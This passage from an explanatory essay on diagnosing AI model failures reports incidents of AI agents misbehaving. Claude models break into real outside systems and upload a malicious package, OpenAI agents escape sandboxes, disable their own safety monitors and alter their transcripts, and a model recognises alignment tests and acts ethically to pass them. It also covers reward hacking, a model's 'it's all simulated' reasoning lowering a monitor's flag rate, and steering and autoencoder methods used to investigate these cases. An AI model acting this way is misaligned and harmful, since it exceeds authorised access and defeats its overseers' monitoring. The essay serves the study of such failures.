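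OpenAI also had no test for flattery in its release process at the time. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. This was a failure of detection, but a test for flattery would also have made the cause easier to find, because OpenAI could have run it on each change separately.

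### Turning activations into text

Training data is too large for anyone to read, so an investigator who suspects it caused a failure needs some idea of what to look for. Natural language autoencoders can provide that idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an autoencoder from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a vector of activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about the vector. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and outputs an estimate of the original vector.

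Training rewards the verbalizer for text that lets the reconstructor get close to the original, and it adjusts the reconstructor to get closer. The score is

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the text leaves out a fair amount of information.

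Text can score well without being true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries written by another model, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting from that style. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the explanations and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

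But the explanations contain many false details. Given activations from a text about a Korean dynasty, for instance, the verbalizer may name a historical source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

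The best example of a diagnosis with this tool concerns early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the user had mentioned vodka, but the word does not seem to have caused the switch to Russian. The verbalizer's text referred to Russian at points before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

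They then looked at five conversations in which the model had switched to five different languages. In each, the explanations mentioned the answer's language well before the model began writing the answer, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from faint and misleading clues.

This suggested that someone might have translated foreign prompts in the training data into English and mistakenly left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn that an English question sometimes calls for a Russian answer, and would have to guess when. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs.

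That is strong support, because the explanation predicted something Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not yet seen. The most direct test would be to correct the pairs, retrain the model and see whether the switching stops. They do not describe such a test, and present the discovery of the data as corroboration. Even so, they got from an odd behaviour to a repairable fault without finding out which weights produced the behaviour.

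In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool and relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how features influence an answer, supported this. The text also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict rather than planned to mislead.

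In a more systematic test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the errors of reward models. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such errors. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

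The tool made success at least four times as likely, but the agents still failed in more than five-sixths of cases. The result also depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained on a later layer often revealed individual quirks but never the idea that connects them. Someone investigating a real failure wouldn't know beforehand which layer to choose.

Agents that could search the training data did better when given only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the crucial documents, than when given the data from all stages. Agents given all the data mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected this kind of fault to come from there.

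Computation also limits the verbalizer's use. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing the activations at every token becomes impractical in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. AI agents often produce much longer records.

### Agents that attacked real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each test asked a model to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to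 get into a security company's database.

The configuration error let the models reach real systems, and correcting it would have prevented the incidents, but it does not explain why the models attacked. In its initial report in July, the company said the models seemed to have believed everything was part of a simulation. The models' written reasoning supports this, since Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings simulated. In September, the company withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

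The investigators had changed their minds after several experiments. They took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real during the incident. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but tended not to while working on the task.

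The investigators also restarted the model just before it committed to uploading the package, and gave it stronger evidence that the network was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. If the model had attacked because it believed the network was simulated, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely. Only a line stating that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22% of runs.

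Momentum seems to be part of the explanation. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when it had taken three steps since the reminder.

Claude Opus 4.7 did much the same thing for a different reason. It attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target, and its reasoning openly called the company real. The investigators changed what it saw just before the attack and measured how often it still interacted with the company's systems:

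| What the investigators added | Share of runs that continued |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A direct instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

For this model, permission mattered, but whether the company was real did not. An engineer who assumed that both models had the same fault would have trained Opus 4.7 to recognise real systems, which it could already do.

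A single record can also mislead. In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When the investigators replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs, so the original record made the model look more likely to stop than it was.

### Reproducing the behaviour in a simulation

The investigators also built simulated versions of the incident, in which an AI system simulates the internet and the only solution lies outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The failure was therefore easy to reproduce in some form, but the results are hard to interpret.

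In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. In about three quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people or programs it met as bots or actors. This time, the models were right that the environment was simulated.

Such a run has two possible explanations. The model might be good at recognizing simulations and attack only when it has correctly recognized one, or it might conclude that it is in a simulation whenever that lets it finish the task. Inside a simulation, both kinds of model would write the same sentence in their reasoning and carry out the same attack. On the real internet, only the second kind would continue.

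For Mythos 5, the original incident suggests the second explanation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have no such incident, so their rates of 31% and 33% could reflect either. Running the models on real systems without restrictions would settle the question, but nobody should do that. The investigators can make their simulations more convincing, as they found that some of the simulated messages read as if an AI had written them. The rates may also be too high because the system running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour.

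The comparison between models is more informative than the rates themselves. The newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to call their surroundings simulated, and even when they did, they were less likely to act harmfully. This suggests that they have improved in more than one way, but it does not show how they would behave in a real incident.

### The search for a cause in training

The investigators then looked for the origin of what they call biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. They found no definitive root cause, but several of their findings make some explanations more likely than others.

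Mythos 5's training records showed mild forms of the habit. The model argued its way around a rule in 3.4% of episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. The habit would probably have become more common if the training had consistently rewarded it.

A narrower search was for reckless, dishonest or destructive acts that the model excused on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These occurred in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in tasks that involved using websites and applications. Some of these tasks were faulty and the intended solution was unavailable, so the model tried things like guessing large numbers of passwords. The websites really were simulated, so training may have taught the model to assume a simulation when in doubt.

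There is also considerable evidence against this cause, though it is the most natural one to suspect. The acts became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on. In the affected kinds of task, Opus 5 committed them slightly more often late in its training than Mythos 5 did (0.21% against 0.14%), yet it did much better in the tests for biased reasoning. Something else must account for at least part of the difference between the two models.

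Another possible cause is that some tasks were left out of training. The company had prepared tasks that reward a model for respecting limits, for example by accepting that a task is impossible. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and one without, and released the one without because employees found it more usable. The investigators now consider this a mistake and think it "likely did contribute" to the model's unusually bad behaviour. But the released version also had a new penalty for asking the user unnecessary questions, so comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of the missing tasks.

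A cleaner experiment started from a copy of Mythos 5 saved partway through reinforcement learning. The investigators continued its training with a broader set of these tasks and compared the result with the released model. Scores for biased reasoning run from 1 to 10, and lower is better:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Saved copy, partway through training | 5.2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
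| Same saved copy, with more tasks about limits | 2.8 |

The additional tasks reduced the habit by about twice as much as the original training did. This is good evidence that they work as a repair, but much weaker evidence about the cause, because the experiment started from a saved copy that already had the habit.

The investigators also suspect that reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the trainers did not intend, drives some of the related behaviour. None of the company's released models carried out a simulated attack that the investigators based on an incident involving OpenAI's agents, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards did so in 38% of runs. Reward hacking can therefore produce such attacks, but the experiment doesn't show that it produced Mythos 5's.

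The model's account of events also made detection harder. One of the company's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about half when the investigators removed that reasoning. The model's claim that everything was simulated had made the monitor less likely to flag the actions, and had also influenced the company's July report.

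In October 2026, OpenAI did not yet have a satisfying explanation for two incidents in which its agents weakened their own monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

### What made some cases easier to solve

Ekka's requirements and the developers' habits suggest three conditions that should make a failure easier to diagnose: a healthy version to compare with, a failure that repeats, and a single discrete fault or change. The main cases fit this pattern fairly well:

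| Failure | Healthy version | Repeatable | Single fault or change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 in vLLM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Explained after months |
| Misrouted requests | Yes | Only on some servers | Yes, and a later change made it worse | Explained and fixed in 30 days |
| Compiler bug | Yes | Only after much work | No, a repair exposed an older fault | Explained and fixed |
| Suspected bug in Sonnet 4 | Yes | No | Unknown | Rolled back, never confirmed |
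| Word limit in Claude Code | Yes | Yes, in broader tests | Yes | Explained and reverted in 4 days |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Rolled back in days, partly explained |
| Replies in Russian | Not needed | Yes | One kind of bad data | Traced to the data |
| Mythos 5's attack | Only models that differ in many ways | Only in simulation | None found | Not explained |

OpenAI had a healthy version of its model and still could not say exactly which change had caused the fault, while the researchers who explained the Russian replies did not rely on one. Having a healthy version therefore does not distinguish the solved cases from the others. Its main benefit is that a company can go back to it before anyone understands the fault.

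Whether a failure can be repeated matters more, although engineers can sometimes make it repeatable. The compiler bug was erratic until they had a short program that triggered it. The suspected bug in Sonnet 4 stayed unconfirmed because they never had such a program for it.

The results best fit a single fault or change, but this is partly circular, because people learn that a failure had one cause by finding that cause. Before anyone searched the data, the Russian replies could have looked like a problem with no single cause, and Mythos 5's behaviour may still turn out to have one cause. Eight cases are also too few to establish a rule, especially since the companies chose which investigations to publish.

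The location of the fault may explain much of the pattern. Serving code can be wrong while the weights are right, so an engineer can run the same weights in two programs and compare the programs component by component. A change in training can alter every weight, so comparing two trained models shows thousands of differences, most of them unrelated to the failure.

The Russian replies are the exception, since that fault came from training and the researchers still found it. They could test a prediction of their explanation by searching a dataset. To check OpenAI's explanation of the flattery, someone would have to train several more versions of GPT-4o. To find out where Mythos 5's habit came from, the investigators would have to go back to a point in training before it appeared, repeat the training with one suspected cause removed at a time, and measure the habit after each run.

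## Why the difficulty returns with new models and new tools

When Anthropic's investigators published their assessment of Mythos 5 in September 2026, they still had no definitive cause, and the company already had two newer models. The fifth premise is that this is normal: developers replace models, and researchers replace methods, before knowledge about them accumulates. This could happen in several ways, some much better supported by evidence than others.

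### What survives a change of model

Shone and Dunlap report that neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" to the output. If Meta trained the same network again from different random weights, neuron 2,760 would probably be unrelated to "John". The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so even a layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion equivalent arrangements.

A catalogue of what each neuron does therefore no longer applies when developers train a new model from scratch. More general findings last longer. Cammarata reports that neurons are about as readable in mixture-of-experts models as in dense ones, and that the results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. An engineer who moves to a new model has to find the "John" neuron again, but can use the same method. More of the catalogue stays valid when developers train an existing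 model further, because the additional training mostly reuses functions that the neurons already have.

How long a diagnosis stays useful also depends on where the fault was. An edit to a neuron is worthless in a model with different neurons. But researchers traced Claude's Russian replies to mismatched training data, and that finding matters for every later model trained on the same data.

### Replacing a model before anyone understands it

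OpenAI ended GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the previous version, without establishing which change had caused it. Moving to a newer model can also prevent failures without anyone diagnosing them. If Anthropic's simulated incidents are a fair guide, switching from Mythos 5 to Opus 5 would prevent more than half of the harm.

Frequent model replacement weakens the incentive to investigate failures. Suppose a company uses each model for six months and an investigation takes four. The diagnosis then helps for at most two months, unless the next model has the same fault.

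Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, make the opposite point, that retraining a flawed model is expensive and may introduce new problems. They would prefer to change only the components responsible, though they admit that this is not yet fully practical. Both points can be true. Retraining a model just to remove one fault is expensive, but a company already planning to train a successor pays little extra to wait for it. Waiting doesn't help if the fault is dangerous and needs fixing now, or if the successor inherits it.

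Losing access to an old model can make diagnosis much harder. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The independent evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved, a research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

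Investigators learned a lot about Mythos 5 by restarting it just before its attack, which requires having the model. Henry also notes that METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability", and concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody examined its internals. That goes a little too far, since existing tools might have revealed nothing useful about such a long episode. But a company can at least keep the weights so that investigators can restart the model later. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

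### Harder leftovers and new kinds of failure

Engineers tend to diagnose easy faults first, so the remaining ones are harder on average. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which 80 take a day each to diagnose and 20 take 50 days each. The average is 10.8 days. Once engineers have diagnosed the 80 easy faults, the average for the rest is 50 days, although no fault has become harder. People working on the remaining faults could easily think that diagnosis is getting worse.

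There is some evidence that certain failures remain as models grow. Orgad and colleagues list hallucinations, bias, the loss of old skills during new training, and sensitivity to small malicious changes in the input as failures that persist or even get worse. But a failure can persist even when people understand its cause, because fixing it is costly. New releases also keep introducing faults that are easy to resolve, such as the word limit in Claude Code, which Anthropic reverted within days.

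New abilities let models fail in ways that weaker models could not. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) discusses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. Anthropic found that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass, which a model that can't recognise tests could not do.

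To remedy this, Anthropic's researchers recorded Sonnet 4.5's activations on a prompt about being in a test and on another about talking to a real user. They subtracted the second set from the first to get a direction for "this is a test", called a steering vector, and then subtracted that direction from the activations during the alignment tests. For example, if two activations are (3, 1) on the first prompt and (1, 1) on the second, the difference is (2, 0), and subtracting it from activations of (2.5, 4) during an alignment test leaves (0.5, 4). With the direction removed, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

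The 8% is hard to interpret because some of the misbehaviour might be a side effect of subtracting a direction. Still, the researchers got much closer to the truth than the 0%, even with an incomplete understanding of the model. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argues that better models also make such work possible, because nobody could study how a model reacts to being tested until models began to notice tests.

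Agents are a less encouraging case. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think that repeated sampling, long conversations and tool use make a model's behaviour much harder to explain. If an agent takes 100 steps and has only two plausible choices at each, it has about 10^30 possible paths. An investigator can replay a few steps near a failure, as Anthropic did, but the cause may be a choice the agent made much earlier.

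### Reasoning that never reaches the text

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Investigators can easily look there for causes. Henry quotes OpenAI's estimate that if its current system for monitoring this reasoning had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

This source of evidence may be getting worse. In Anthropic's December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The July agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

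Tools that read activations could make up for some of this loss. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced one in July called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output number would change if each activation changed slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text and uses the result to translate a layer's activations into concepts the model is ready to put into words. It can reveal reasoning that never appears in the output.

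But Gurnee and colleagues also find a much larger amount of automatic processing beneath these concepts. The lens might miss a fault in that processing, just as a person's account of riding a bicycle leaves out most of what keeps them upright.

Unlike the other mechanisms, unwritten reasoning makes each case harder to diagnose. New releases, for example, mostly add cases. So far the evidence for a trend comes from a few comparisons between recent models. Companies could also try to slow the trend by training models to keep their reasoning readable, though that might make them perform somewhat worse.

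### Every tool needs its own tests

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) uses this result as a warning about interpretability tools. It reviews evidence that several kinds of tool, including sparse autoencoders and even causal experiments, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

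The salmon's apparent emotions came from running many tests without correcting for their number. If an engineer checks 286,000 neurons for a link with a failure, and each irrelevant neuron has a one in 1,000 chance of passing, about 286 will pass by luck. A stricter threshold fixes this problem but not others. For example, a tool may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network has learned. Running the tool on a random network is a good way to expose such problems.

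Even a good tool may need correcting soon after its release. In October, three months after the J-lens appeared, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in the text produced noisy values that corrupted the lens's averages. If nine positions give a value of 1 and one gives 51, the average is 6, which matches none of them. Their version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each, and learns to ignore the clusters that give poor results. It also includes an improvement from another revision, the R-lens. An engineer who had based a diagnosis on the original J-lens would have good reason to recheck that diagnosis.

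*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique from 2026, objects that users of natural language autoencoders can't trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that the explanation may be a fabricated account of the reasoning they want to monitor. With sparse autoencoders, even experts using a purpose-built tool could not reliably tell a bad feature from a bad description.

Frequent changes of tool slow diagnosis, but researchers don't have to invent every test from scratch. They can use random networks and planted faults to check almost any tool, including future ones.

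### From extracted rules back to neurons

In the 1990s, some researchers tried to understand trained networks by extracting if-then rules from them. They hoped an expert could read the rules and trace a failure to a particular bad one. However, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the conventional wisdom for decades was that nobody could understand the inside of a network, and he credits Chris Olah as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme to do so.

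The number of rules grew quickly. Suppose a neuron becomes active when at least 5 of its 10 on-off inputs are on. If each rule lists specific inputs, every set of five needs its own rule, which makes 252 rules. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik solved this by allowing rules of the form "at least 5 of these 10". But their solution works best when the inputs have similar weights and meanings that people can recognise. Later networks had millions of unequal weights, and a set of rules short enough to read left out too much of what they did.

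Saliency maps had a more modest aim, to highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. An engineer might then see that a classifier was using the background rather than the animal. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and found that the maps from some popular methods hardly changed. A map that barely depends on the trained weights can't help find a fault in them. Other methods passed this test, but saliency maps in general lost credibility as a way of explaining networks.

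Researchers who studied circuits wanted to understand the neurons themselves and trace how they work together. A fault would then be a neuron or connection that did the wrong thing. According to Cammarata, researchers first studied networks directly, then fell back on learned dictionaries of features because the neurons seemed too tangled to understand.

Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would untangle a network's activations, and a team at DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on the method. The team later thought it had learned little in the first half of that year, because it was mostly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. Nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction needed to be before it was useful.

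The team learned much more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, the team had predicted that a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) would handle unfamiliar data better if it used only a few interpretable features. This was mostly false, and the autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. In 2025 the team reported these negative results and gave the method a lower priority.

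Nanda now thinks that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simple probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want. An engineer with an unexplained failure often doesn't know which concept to look for, so sparse autoencoders are still useful for diagnosis despite the negative results. In the June *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) still called them a valuable tool and proposed a new version.

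The return to neurons in 2026 fits even less well with the premise that researchers lose what they knew whenever they change methods. Cammarata went back to a network from 2014, retrained it and reinterpreted examples from the early work on circuits, which would have been impossible if the earlier knowledge had been lost. Confidence in saliency maps and sparse autoencoders fell because researchers ran tests that these methods could fail, which is a kind of progress.

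Researchers still waste a lot of time before anyone runs such a test. Orgad and colleagues blame the lack of clear signals of success in interpretability, where researchers can publish a new method that nobody has put to use. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, 21.8% drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

### Two laboratories change direction

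Google DeepMind's team announced on 1 December 2025 that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and had turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first.

Part of the reason was disappointment with ambitious work, the team's own and other people's. The researchers thought near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach. The obstacles they listed included superposition, self-repair, the errors of sparse autoencoders and the cost of networks designed to be interpretable. They also saw new opportunities, since models had begun to show more of the behaviour that safety researchers worry about. And they wanted their work to be useful within about ten years, or sooner if advanced AI arrives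 in the next two to five years.

A year later, Anthropic's update of 3 December 2026 gave somewhat different reasons. Lindsey emphasises the need to explain recent incidents and the risk that models' written reasoning will become less informative. The team wants to monitor activations better and to predict how training will shape later models. It has also started to describe what models do at different levels of abstraction, rather than only in terms of their smallest parts.

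Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic says that full understanding is impossible. DeepMind comes closer, because its team believes the ambitious approach has made too little progress to justify so many researchers. But Nanda, Engels and colleagues "can't rule out" that it would work with enough time, and call it one bet among several. Anthropic mainly changes which work comes first. Its reasons would apply even if the ambitious approach were going well, because a company can't wait for a complete account of its model before investigating an attack.

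One of DeepMind's reasons may already be weaker. If the 2026 neuron studies are right, superposition is less of an obstacle than the team believed in 2025. The team's other reasons do not depend on whether single neurons are readable.

Some researchers worry that the pragmatic approach gives up too much. One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its expected benefits, let alone benefits within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that researchers who judge everything by measured results will keep whatever beats simpler methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the network. But a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability welcomed the change and said the outcome had been foreseeable.

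The new approach seems mostly good for diagnosis. Among other tasks, DeepMind's team suggests predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, which is a large part of diagnosis. The critics' worry still matters in the long run, because a team that explains one incident after another may learn little that applies to the next model. That would make the fifth premise more true than it is now.

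### Better investigators

The argument that the difficulty won't return relies heavily on AI agents. Agents have been able to repair networks like those in Bench the Weights for only a few months, and Tigges and colleagues already use them to run experiments on neurons. So when a new model arrives, agents can repeat work that once took researchers months, and they will probably do it better each time.

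Networks have not necessarily become easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that more accurate image classifiers were not generally easier to interpret, and on one measure they may have been harder. Cammarata's retrained classifier suggests that newer architectures can make networks easier to understand, but it was much smaller than the models companies now release, and for the largest of those, better investigators are more likely to help than simpler networks.

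### Comparing two rates

Better investigators reduce the difficulty only if they improve faster than the work grows. If a new failures appear each month and engineers diagnose d of them, the backlog after t months is

starting backlog + (a − d) × t,

as long as there is still a backlog to work on. The following numbers are invented:

| | New failures per month | Diagnoses per month | Change in backlog after a year |
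|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 15 | +60 |
| Better tools, same models | 20 | 30 | −120, or until none are left |
| Better tools, new models | 40 | 30 | +120 |

In the last row, engineers diagnose twice as many failures as they did at first, but the backlog also grows twice as fast. The premise can therefore hold even when engineers have solved many cases, and the number of unsolved cases can grow without engineers getting worse at diagnosis.

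We can't tell from the published investigations how often models fail or how often engineers diagnose the failures, because companies chose which cases to publish. To find out, someone would have to count all failures above a fixed level of seriousness, relative to how much people use the models. They would also have to record how many of these failures engineers diagnose, and how many they diagnose while the model is still in use. Serious failures should have their own totals, because a single count would give a misspelt name the same weight as an attack on a company.

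Planted faults could separate improvements in investigators from changes in models. Suppose last year's agents diagnose 40% of the faults in last year's models, while this year's agents diagnose 70% of those faults but only 50% of comparable faults in this year's models. The agents have then improved by 30 points, the new models are 20 points harder to diagnose, and the overall diagnosis rate has risen by 10 points. While its networks stay the same, Bench the Weights can measure only the agents' improvement. To measure the other two changes, researchers would have to plant faults in each new generation of large models.

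Researchers could also test how much work on an old model helps with diagnosing faults in a new one. They could give one group of agents everything known about the old model and another group only the general methods, then compare how quickly they diagnose faults in the new model. If the two groups did equally well, detailed knowledge of the old model would have helped little.

### Medicine and software

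Doctors can find the cause of most broken bones and many infections, but new diseases such as AIDS and Covid-19 still appear. As fewer people died of infections in the twentieth century, more lived long enough to develop cancer and dementia, which are harder to treat. The remaining cases were harder on average even though medicine had greatly improved.

A catalogue of a network's neurons, the closest thing it has to an anatomy, may not apply to the next model. Medicine doesn't have this problem, because human anatomy changes so slowly that a good description of the heart's valves from 1900 is still useful.

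Software changes much faster than the human body, but programmers have found ways to keep what they learn. When they fix a bug, they often write a test that would have caught it and run that test on every later version. Engineers can do the same with language models, because a test for flattery works on any model that answers in text, whatever its internal structure.

Such a test can show that an old failure has returned, but the cause may be different this time. Also, an ordinary program can detect that it is being tested only if a programmer gives it a way to, but Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested and passed the test.
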